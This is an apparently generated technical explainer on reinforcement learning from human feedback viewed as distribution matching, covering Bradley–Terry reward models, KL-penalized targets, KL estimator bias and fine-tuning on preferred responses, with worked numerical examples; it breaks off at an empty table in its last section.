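# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and distribution matching to preferred data

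## Background: human comparisons, reward models and language models as distributions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between responses. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between supervised fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

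Researchers describe a model trained on human comparisons between responses either as learning to maximize a score or as learning to imitate a distribution of good responses. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) call these reward maximization and distribution matching in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The difference matters, for example, when a question has two equally good answers. A model that only maximizes a score can give the same answer every time without lowering its score, whereas a model that imitates a distribution with half its probability on each answer should give each about half the time.

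Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, trace the two descriptions of a language model, as a distribution and as a policy, to a change of vocabulary between training stages. During pretraining, the long first stage on large collections of text, researchers treat the model as a probability distribution and fit it to what people wrote. When they turn to human preferences, they call the same network a policy, the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that selects actions, and train it to earn reward. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) goes further, arguing that the problem of aligning a model with preferences is defined without rewards, so maximizing them needs a separate justification. That depends on how one defines the problem. If the goal is output that people judge to be good, a score for goodness is a fairly natural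 way to express it.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y = (y₁, …, y_T) gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

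The last token of a response is a special symbol that ends it. If a response has three tokens, including the end symbol, and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Every finite response gets a probability this way, and these probabilities add up to one as long as the model is certain to stop eventually. Aboulalaâ (2026) spells out this condition in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. So a language model that produces one token at a time is also a probability distribution over complete responses. A high probability here means that a response is typical of the text the model learned from, not that it is correct.

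Supervised fine-tuning trains this distribution on examples. People write responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss, the average of −ln π(y | x) over those examples, as small as possible. Nothing in this recipe mentions a target distribution, but there is one. Write p_D for the distribution of responses in the dataset, so that p_D(y) is the share of examples for this prompt in which the response was y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p_D to the model, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, is

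KL(p_D ‖ π) = Σ p_D(y) · ln [p_D(y) / π(y)] = (average of −ln π) − (entropy of p_D).

The entropy term depends only on the data, so the loss and the divergence have the same gradient with respect to the model's parameters and are minimized by the same parameters. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It also notes that the loss on a response is the sum of the losses on its tokens, which is how engineers compute it. Training a model to imitate examples is therefore literally distribution matching, with the distribution of the examples as the target.

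Matching the dataset exactly is a poor target, because the distribution that fits a finite dataset perfectly gives probability zero to every response outside it. As Aboulalaâ explains, the network avoids this because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learns from one example carries over to prompts it has never seen. The useful target is therefore the unknown distribution from which the examples came. The network generally cannot represent that distribution exactly, but with enough data, training by this loss leads to the closest approximation it can represent, where "closest" means smallest KL divergence in one particular direction.

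### The two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of ln [P(y)/Q(y)] over responses y sampled from P. It is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are identical. It is not symmetric. When P is the target and Q is the model, KL(P ‖ Q) is called forward KL and averages over the target's samples. Reverse KL, KL(Q ‖ P), averages over the model's samples.

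If the model can represent the target exactly, both directions have the same minimum, so the choice between them doesn't affect the ideal result. The choice matters when the model can only approximate the target. Suppose four possible responses have target probabilities (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45), and the only available models are a uniform one, with 0.25 on each response, and a peaked one, (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). With natural logarithms, the divergences are as follows.

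| Model | Forward KL(target ‖ model) | Reverse KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Peaked | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The uniform model is closer to the target by forward KL, and the peaked model is closer by reverse KL. Most of this reversal comes from the fourth response, which has probability 0.45 under the target and 0.05 under the peaked model, a ratio of nine. Forward KL weights the logarithm of that ratio by the target's 0.45, which adds 0.99 to the total. Reverse KL weights it by the model's 0.05 and flips the sign, so the response lowers the total by 0.11. Reverse KL mainly penalizes probability where the target has little. The uniform model puts 0.25 on each of the two rare responses, and each adds 0.40 to its reverse KL.

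Supervised fine-tuning on data with exactly these frequencies would favor the uniform model, because its average loss is 1.39, compared with 1.72 for the peaked model. The difference between these losses equals the difference between the forward divergences, which follows from the identity above.

Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a region of high probability. A result in *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, makes the second label exact for one case. If the target is a mixture of components that do not overlap, and the model must be a single one of them, the reverse KL for each component is minus the logarithm of its weight in the mixture. The heaviest component therefore has the lowest reverse KL, and omitting the others adds no further penalty. Forward KL would be infinite for all of these models, since each gives probability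 zero to responses that the target produces.

Outside such restricted cases, the labels are less predictive than they seem. For example, Lambert reviews experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning preserved a model's older abilities better than fine-tuning on examples did, the opposite of what the labels suggest. He argues that a pretrained model already has many modes, and that training on its own samples can shift one of them without changing the rest.

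### Why comparisons, and how researchers collect them

Before turning to comparisons, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with minimizing forward KL to a set of demonstrations. The loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing another synonym. It also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the bad ones. Demonstrations are also expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) adds that qualities like tone or harmlessness are hard to pin down in one correct response, and that people often find it much easier to choose the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

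Stiennon and colleagues collected human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For each post, they took summaries from several sources, including the current model, the initial model and the poster, and sent pairs to paid labelers, who picked the better one. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labelers liked but its researchers thought were fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers to match the researchers' standard. On a subset of tasks, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

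Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, a model that set the pattern for much later work. They hired about 40 contractors and, to speed up collection, asked them to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at once. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. These pairs are far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all pairs from a prompt together in one training step. Other teams let annotators express degrees of preference on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes that teams usually still reduce these answers to a binary signal before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

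Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are alike, this rate could come from annotators who share one preference but each pick the favored response only about 84% of the time. It could equally come from annotators who are perfectly consistent, with 16% preferring the opposite response from the rest. Pooled comparisons can't show which is the case if each pair has only one judgment and the annotators aren't identified.

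### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Dumoulin and colleagues also present under its name in psychology, the Luce choice rule. Each response y has a reward r(y), and an annotator who compares a with b picks a with probability

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

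A small example, also used in later sections, shows what this implies. It has one prompt and four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The second column lists their probabilities under the reference model π0, which is the language model before any training on preferences.

| Response | Reference probability π0 | e^r | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.15 | 4 | 1.386 |
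| D | 0.05 | 4 | 1.386 |

The reference model's most common response, A, is the one people like least. The two best responses, C and D, are equally good, but the reference model is three times as likely to produce C as D. Under Bradley–Terry, B beats A in 67% of comparisons. C and D each beat A 80% of the time and B 67% of the time, and each wins half the comparisons between them.

These percentages depend on one another. The odds of C against A are 4 to 1, which is the odds of C against B (2 to 1) times the odds of B against A (2 to 1). Four responses form six pairs, but three reward gaps determine all six probabilities. Real annotators' preferences may not fit this pattern. If people preferred B to A, C to B, and A to C, no assignment of rewards could reproduce those preferences. *Beyond RLHF* acknowledges this limitation but keeps the model as the conventional choice.

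The model also uses disagreement among annotators to measure the size of the reward gap. C's reward is 1.386 above A's because one annotator in five chooses A. If annotators chose C 94% of the time, the gap would be about twice as large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) interprets the Bradley–Terry model literally, as a description of how a noisy labeler generates answers. Dumoulin and colleagues go further and interpret the values e^r, scaled to sum to one, as the annotator's own distribution.

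### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually itself a language model. Engineers remove its final output layer and put in its place a small component that turns the network's internal summary of prompt and response into a single number. They then fit it by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

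−ln σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. Say that annotators compared A and C a hundred times and chose C in eighty cases. With no gap between the rewards the average loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.500 when the gap reaches ln 4 = 1.386, the value at which the predicted win rate equals the observed 80%, and a gap of 3 brings it back up to 0.649, because the twenty choices of A have become too surprising. Had C won all hundred, the loss would go on falling however wide the gap became, and the comparisons alone would never settle on a finite reward.

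This loss depends only on differences in reward. Adding ten to all four rewards changes none of the comparison probabilities, and the added constant can differ between prompts because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Researchers therefore choose the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of 0, and in the four-response example A has reward 0. Rescaling the rewards, however, does change the probabilities. If every reward were doubled, C would be predicted to beat A sixteen times out of seventeen, which would not match the data.

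In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood converges to the true reward if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward is a linear function of known features. They also show that a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail, since predicting which of two given responses people will prefer is a different task from guiding a model toward new ones.

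### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, the last step trains the language model π to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where y is a sample from π itself, and both terms are averages over prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model, and the number β > 0 sets its strength. In practice π0 is a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Training proceeds by sampling responses from the current model, giving each one the score r(y) − β · ln [π(y)/π0(y)], and nudging the parameters so that responses with high scores become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much any single update can change the model. Ouyang and colleagues also tried an extra term that keeps up performance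 on pretraining text, and the models they call InstructGPT include it. The theoretical work on RLHF mostly leaves it out.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the model to keep exploring and deters it from collapsing onto a single mode, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful. Korbak and colleagues describe how, without the penalty, a model rewarded for avoiding toxic language may degenerate into producing a single nonsensical but non-toxic sequence.

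On the example prompt, the reference model's expected reward is 0.30 × 0.693 + 0.20 × 1.386 = 0.485. Its divergence from itself is zero, so its value under the full objective is also 0.485 for any β. A model that gives each of the four responses probability 0.25 has a higher expected reward, 0.866, but its divergence from the reference model is 0.311. Its objective is therefore 0.555 with β = 1, which is higher than the reference model's, and 0.244 with β = 2, which is lower. Adding a constant to all the rewards would change every model's objective by the same amount and so would not affect the ranking. Doubling the rewards would have the same effect on the ranking as halving β, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the reward model used with it.

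Neither of these two models maximizes the objective. For each β the objective has a single maximizer, a distribution that we can write in terms of π0 and r. Each later section computes its method's result for this prompt, starting from the same reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

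## RLHF with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Without the penalty, training would maximize only the expected reward E[r(y)]. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so in the four-response example no model can score above 1.386, and a model reaches that value only if it never produces A or B. Moving 0.01 of probability from B to C raises the expected reward by 0.007. Always producing C is optimal, as is always producing D or any mixture of the two. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the same point about rewards that are either 0 or 1, where infinitely many models share the top score, so expected reward gives no reason to prefer one of them.

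Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse. They stress that it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible response, because the reward would still have the same kind of maximizer. They also cite reports of less fluent and less varied text after reward maximization in tasks including translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

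Collapse is less obviously a problem when the reward is perfect, because if C really is the best answer, there seems to be no reason to produce anything else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that for translation or summarization one may want only the single best output, but they argue that a full distribution also indicates how uncertain the model is, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the most probable output need not be the one with the highest reward. A better reason to avoid collapse is that people sometimes want variety, which a reward for single responses does not encourage.

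### Deriving the target distribution

The KL penalty changes the optimum, and a few lines of algebra give the new one. For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln [π(y) / π0(y)].

Since r(y) equals β · ln e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln [π(y) / (π0(y) · e^(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the RLHF target:

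p_β(y) = π0(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Replacing the denominator by Z · p_β(y) and taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ p_β).

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the model to p_β. This divergence differs from the one in the penalty, which measures distance from π0. Korbak and colleagues proved the equivalence, and noted that Ziegler and colleagues had stated the optimum in 2019 without deriving it. The equivalence also holds when the model can represent only some distributions, so the available model with the highest objective is also the closest to p_β in reverse KL.

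The example confirms the identity. With β = 1, Z is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.9, so the highest possible objective is ln 1.9 = 0.642. The uniform model's objective of 0.555 is 0.087 below this maximum, and the reference model's objective of 0.485 is 0.157 below it. These gaps equal the models' reverse KL divergences from the target.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
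| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.485 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.076 | 0.641 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.803 | 0.161 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.163 | 1.075 | 0.561 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.749 | 0.250 | 1.385 | 1.598 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 1.609 |

As β falls, B first gains probability and then loses it. A response gains probability as long as its reward is above the target's current average reward, and B's reward of 0.693 is above that average only at the start. C stays three times as probable as D in every row because their rewards are equal, which keeps their ratio the same as in the reference model.

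Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference model restricted to its top-scoring responses. Here those are C and D, which have a total probability of 0.20 under the reference model, so the target's KL divergence from the reference model approaches −ln 0.20 = 1.609. Any positive β gives a single optimum, which approaches probabilities of 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D as β shrinks, but with no penalty at all, every mixture of C and D is optimal.

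β is hard to interpret. Dymetman suggests specifying what share of responses should be acceptable and calculating β from that. If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a target with 90% correct answers requires a β of about 0.23 when the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 when it is right half the time.

In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which he calls strictly more general. Distribution matching is more general as a procedure, since other methods specify a target directly and can minimize forward KL instead of reverse KL. The claim is less true of the targets, because any distribution p that gives every response positive probability is the RLHF target for the reward r(y) = β · ln [p(y)/π0(y)]. In practice, though, one would have to choose p first to arrive at this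 reward.

### The reference model as a prior

Sampling responses from the reference model and discarding some of them can also produce the target distribution. If the rewards in the example are shifted so that the highest is 0, e^r can be read as the probability that a response passes a test and is kept. A passes a quarter of the time, B half the time, and C and D always. Of all samples, 12.5% are A's that pass, 15% are B's, 15% are C's and 5% are D's, for a total of 47.5%. Among the responses that pass, the shares of A, B, C and D are 0.263, 0.316, 0.316 and 0.105, which is the target at β = 1.

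This calculation is Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a belief about which response to expect before any evidence, and the exponentiated reward is the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley define a yes-or-no variable for whether a response passes the test, with probability e^r of passing, and show that the RLHF target is the prior conditioned on passing. Lowering β is equivalent to counting the same evidence more times. With β = 0.5, each response in effect has to pass two independent tests, so the probabilities of passing become 1/16, 1/4, 1 and 1.

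RLHF searches for network parameters that bring the model as close as possible to the posterior in reverse KL, rather than filtering samples in this way. Statisticians call this variational inference, and they use it for many problems in which the exact posterior is easy to write down but hard to sample from. On this reading, the penalty brings the prior into the objective, so it is no longer an ad hoc way to restrain training.

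Bayes' rule doesn't require the evidence to take the form e^(r/β), though. Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio of e^r for two responses gives the odds that annotators prefer one to the other, but for an arbitrary score the exponential is a convention. Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat it as one option among several. If a dialogue system must never swear, for example, one could instead take the reference model, set the probability of every response containing a swear word to zero and rescale the rest.

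They think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of which distribution the model should have from the choice of how to approximate it. A model may behave badly because its target distribution was wrong or because training never got close to a good target. Filtering and variational inference can share a target and still fail in different ways. Filtering gets the distribution right but wastes samples, while variational inference trains a model that takes little compute to sample from but only approximates the target.

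The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in its account. It offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and it does not explain why expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. Part of this pattern follows from the formula for the target. Near the reference model, the gain in reward is proportional to 1/β and the divergence to 1/β², so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. In the table, the gain over the reference model divided by the square root of the divergence is 0.78 at β = 2, and 0.79 at both β = 1 and β = 0.5. But these are optimal models at different values of β, and it is still unexplained why a model partway through training at one fixed β should follow a similar pattern.

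### Does matching the target explain RLHF's success?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley draw a stronger conclusion from the equivalence, arguing that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success and that reinforcement learning is only another way to describe the method. They consider removing each ingredient of RLHF in turn. Reinforcement learning without the divergence term leads to degenerate models, but minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. As evidence, they cite a method that minimizes forward KL to an explicit target and gets results comparable to RLHF's.

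Experiments on the penalized objective alone can't settle this, because the two descriptions of it are algebraically identical. The argument depends on closely related cases, and much more evidence about them has appeared since 2022. Most of it comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward is 1 or 0 and involves no human comparisons.

#### Training without the penalty

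Some newer training recipes omit the penalty. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers, *Understanding R1-Zero-like training* and *DAPO*, that advocate dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. These recipes should fail if unpenalized training always leads to degenerate models.

One reason runs without a penalty need not fail is that the collapse result describes the optimum, and training starts at the reference model and stops before reaching it. For example, an idealized update with no penalty could multiply each response's probability by e^(0.1·r(y)) and rescale the results to sum to one. Ten such updates take the reference model exactly to the RLHF target for β = 1, and twenty take it to the target for β = 0.5, so stopping early has the same effect as the penalty in this idealized case.

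Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report experiments in *RL's Razor* that support this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with no explicit KL penalty. Their reinforcement learning algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning reached the same new-task performance only by losing older abilities. The reinforcement learning models also stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence.

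To find the cause, the team compared four training methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they used responses sampled from the current model, and two used fixed data. In each pair, one method pushed the model away from wrong answers and the other did not. Both on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model, so the difference came from the source of the samples rather than the negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty, and reports that supervised fine-tuning causes substantially less forgetting if engineers regenerate its data from the current model at every epoch.

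Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and a convex family of models, policy-gradient training converges under some regularity conditions to the fully correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If C and D were the only correct responses in the example, that model would give them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the same values that penalized training approaches as the penalty shrinks to zero. This would mean that unpenalized reinforcement learning has an implicit target, which is the same one used in distribution matching.

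The theorem idealizes training, however, and neural networks do not form a convex family. Suppose that each response in the example had its own adjustable score, from which the model computed its probabilities. An ordinary gradient step on expected reward changes each score in proportion to the response's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. C's score therefore rises three times as fast as D's at the start, although their rewards are equal. C's lead keeps growing as long as A or B has any probability left, so the ratio of C's probability to D's rises above the original 3 to 1. This fits the claim in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the expected-reward objective itself creates pressure toward collapse, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure only if engineers tune it carefully.

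*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the diversity of a model's outputs declines continuously during training without a KL term, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. According to its analysis, the KL term is worthwhile when the starting model is already capable, but can hold back learning when that model is weak. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, likewise found that a larger KL coefficient in GRPO delayed the collapse of training but gave significantly lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

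The first half of the 2022 argument therefore needs a qualification. Unpenalized training tends toward collapse, but it can be useful long before then. That useful period is shorter when the reward is learned from human comparisons, because the reward model's scores are reliable only near the responses it was trained on.

#### Matching a distribution without reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task in which a network labels images of digits, and any label with the same parity as the digit counts as correct. This let them calculate which fully correct labeling was closest to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on that labeling preserved more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did. They also used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the outputs of another model trained by reinforcement learning, and the two had the same balance of new and old abilities.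 In both cases, the distribution the model learned mattered more than the algorithm, much as Korbak, Perez and Buckley would predict.

But supervised fine-tuning on arbitrary correct labels also minimizes a divergence, and it forgot the most, so minimizing a divergence doesn't by itself explain why RLHF succeeds. The target also has to be close to the reference model. A KL penalty can keep it close, and so can on-policy sampling with limited training, though less predictably. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that they tested only small and moderate-sized models, and that they don't know why moving away from the reference model on the new task damages older abilities.

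The direction of the divergence may matter too. In the digit task, KL(π0 ‖ π), which averages over the starting model's responses, predicted forgetting slightly better than KL(π ‖ π0), with quadratic fits explaining 96% and 93% of the variance, respectively. The RLHF penalty uses KL(π ‖ π0). *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising β shrinks KL(π ‖ π0) drastically, while KL(π0 ‖ π) falls much more slowly. A strong penalty can therefore leave a model that no longer produces some of the reference model's responses, even though the responses it does produce are all likely under the reference model.

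### What separates the trained model from the target

The formula for the target assumes perfect optimization by a model that can represent any distribution. The simplest difference in practice is limited exploration, since the model learns only from responses it samples. If training draws five responses to the example prompt from the reference model, there is a 77% chance that D is not among them, and the batch then gives no evidence that D is as good as C. Real prompts have far more possible responses, and an excellent one may be so improbable that it is never sampled. The target still gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, because the formula includes every response.

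The network may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. He trained a model that conditioned each token only on the preceding one, so it had no general way to make the ends match. With β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine valid sequences, the same token repeated three times. Another model of the same kind was much closer to the ideal distribution in forward KL, but only 39% of its outputs were valid, compared with 35% before training. Neither model is a good substitute for the target, and which is better depends on whether validity or coverage matters more.

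Training may not reach the target distribution even when the model can represent it. When Dymetman conditioned the model on both earlier tokens, exact gradient ascent still collapsed at small β, because the steep gain from producing valid sequences pushed the model toward a single sequence early on. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Lowering β gradually might therefore give quite a different result from using the final value from the start.

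### Biased gradients of the KL penalty

The penalty can also be implemented incorrectly. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers estimate KL(π ‖ π0) from the model's samples, one token at a time. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the current model's. The simplest estimator, K1, is −ln ρ. A popular alternative, K3, is ρ − 1 − ln ρ. Both average to the true divergence. If each response in the example were a single token, the uniform model's K1 values for A, B, C and D would be −0.693, −0.182, 0.511 and 1.609, and its K3 values would be 0.307, 0.018, 0.111 and 0.809. Both sets average 0.311, but K3 is never negative and varies less.

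An estimator of the penalty can have the correct average and still produce the wrong gradient. When the model's parameters change, the estimate for each response changes, and so does how often the model samples that response. Both changes affect the average over the model's samples. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in sampling frequencies, while adding it to the training loss captures only the change in the estimates.

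The gradient of the K1 estimate averages to zero, as Korbak and colleagues had shown. Subtracting K1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss contributes only noise. K3 gives a biased gradient whether it is in the reward or the loss. The original RLHF recipe, with PPO, puts the penalty in the reward. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations by training two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems.

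| Estimator | Position | Gradient of the reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of K3 in the loss is the gradient of the forward divergence KL(π0 ‖ π) for each token, which explains why it is stable. This penalty is sensible, but it belongs to a different objective from RLHF's, with a different optimum. In the single-token version of the example with β = 1, training would converge to about (0.275, 0.266, 0.345, 0.115) instead of the RLHF target (0.263, 0.316, 0.316, 0.105), so B loses probability and the other three responses gain some. For long responses the mismatch is harder to calculate, because each token's penalty depends on the tokens before it.

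The correct gradient also gave better results. With β = 0.05, Qwen models trained with K1 in the reward scored on average 6.21% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests than those trained with K3 in the loss, and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For the Llama model, the gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%), so the size of the benefit outside the training subject depends on the model. Smaller values of β also did better than larger ones, which is unsurprising when the reward checks the final answer and is hard to exploit. It would be risky to apply that finding to a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

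All of this assumes that the samples come from the current model. Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a slightly older copy, and then none of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilized such runs, which became unstable without any penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that each form of the penalty needs when the samples come from another model, and shows that GRPO's KL term lacks the correct ones. The corrected algorithm was up to 6 percentage points more accurate than DAPO on competition mathematics, but it also limited large weights in a new way, so the correction may account for only part of the gain.

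## Supervised training on the preferred responses, and best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to train on preferred data is supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. An engineer samples two responses to each prompt from the reference model, asks an annotator to pick the better one, and fine-tunes the model on the winners. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the distribution of its dataset, so the target here is the distribution of the winners.

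### The winners' distribution

Write w(y) for the win rate of response y, the probability that it beats a response sampled from the reference model. A response paired with a copy of itself wins half the time. The first sample is y with probability π0(y), and it then wins with probability w(y). The same holds for the second sample, so the probability that the winner is y is

p_win(y) = 2 · π0(y) · w(y).

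In the four-response example, A's win rate is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.39.

| Response | Reference probability | Win rate w | Winners' distribution | Reward r | ln w, shifted so that A has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.693 | 0.344 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.386 | 0.585 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 1.386 | 0.585 |

Training on the winners raises the expected reward from 0.485 to 0.617. A is still the most common response.

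No win rate exceeds 1, so one round can at most double a response's probability. An excellent response that the reference model produces once in a million samples would appear at most twice in a million. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, that if the annotator picks one response out of K, no probability grows by a factor of K or more. They regard a small K as regularization. The RLHF target has no such fixed limit, because it multiplies each probability by e^(r/β)/Z, which can be very large for a rare response when β is small.

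The winners' distribution is nevertheless an RLHF target. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average of w over the reference model's responses is 1/2, and

p_win(y) = π0(y) · e^(ln w(y)) / (1/2).

This is the RLHF target for β = 1 with ln w(y) as the reward, so the two methods differ in the reward they imply. The implied reward in the last column of the table is compressed, especially at the top, where the gap between B and C is 0.241 instead of 0.693. A response that already beats most others has little room to raise its win rate. The implied reward also depends on the reference probabilities. If they were reversed, with 0.05 on A and 0.50 on D, the gap between B and C would be 0.365, even though annotators' opinions of B and C had not changed.

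The compression loses little expected reward in this example. The winners' distribution has a KL divergence of 0.029 from the reference model and an expected reward of 0.617, while the RLHF target at the same divergence (β of about 2.3) has an expected reward of 0.618. The main limitation of a single round is that it moves the model only a short distance from the reference model.

The implied reward gets closer to the original one when annotators choose among more responses. Some image generators, such as Midjourney, show users four pictures and let them pick one. If annotators choose among K responses with probabilities proportional to e^r, the winners' distribution for K = 4 is (0.325, 0.332, 0.257, 0.086). As K grows, the quality of the competing responses averages out, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches π0(y) · e^r(y) / Z. This limit is the ordinary RLHF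 target for β = 1, which is (0.263, 0.316, 0.316, 0.105) in the example.

### Repeating the filter

To go further, one can sample new pairs from the fine-tuned model, collect new choices and train again. If every round uses pairs and the same Bradley–Terry annotators, the example changes as follows.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
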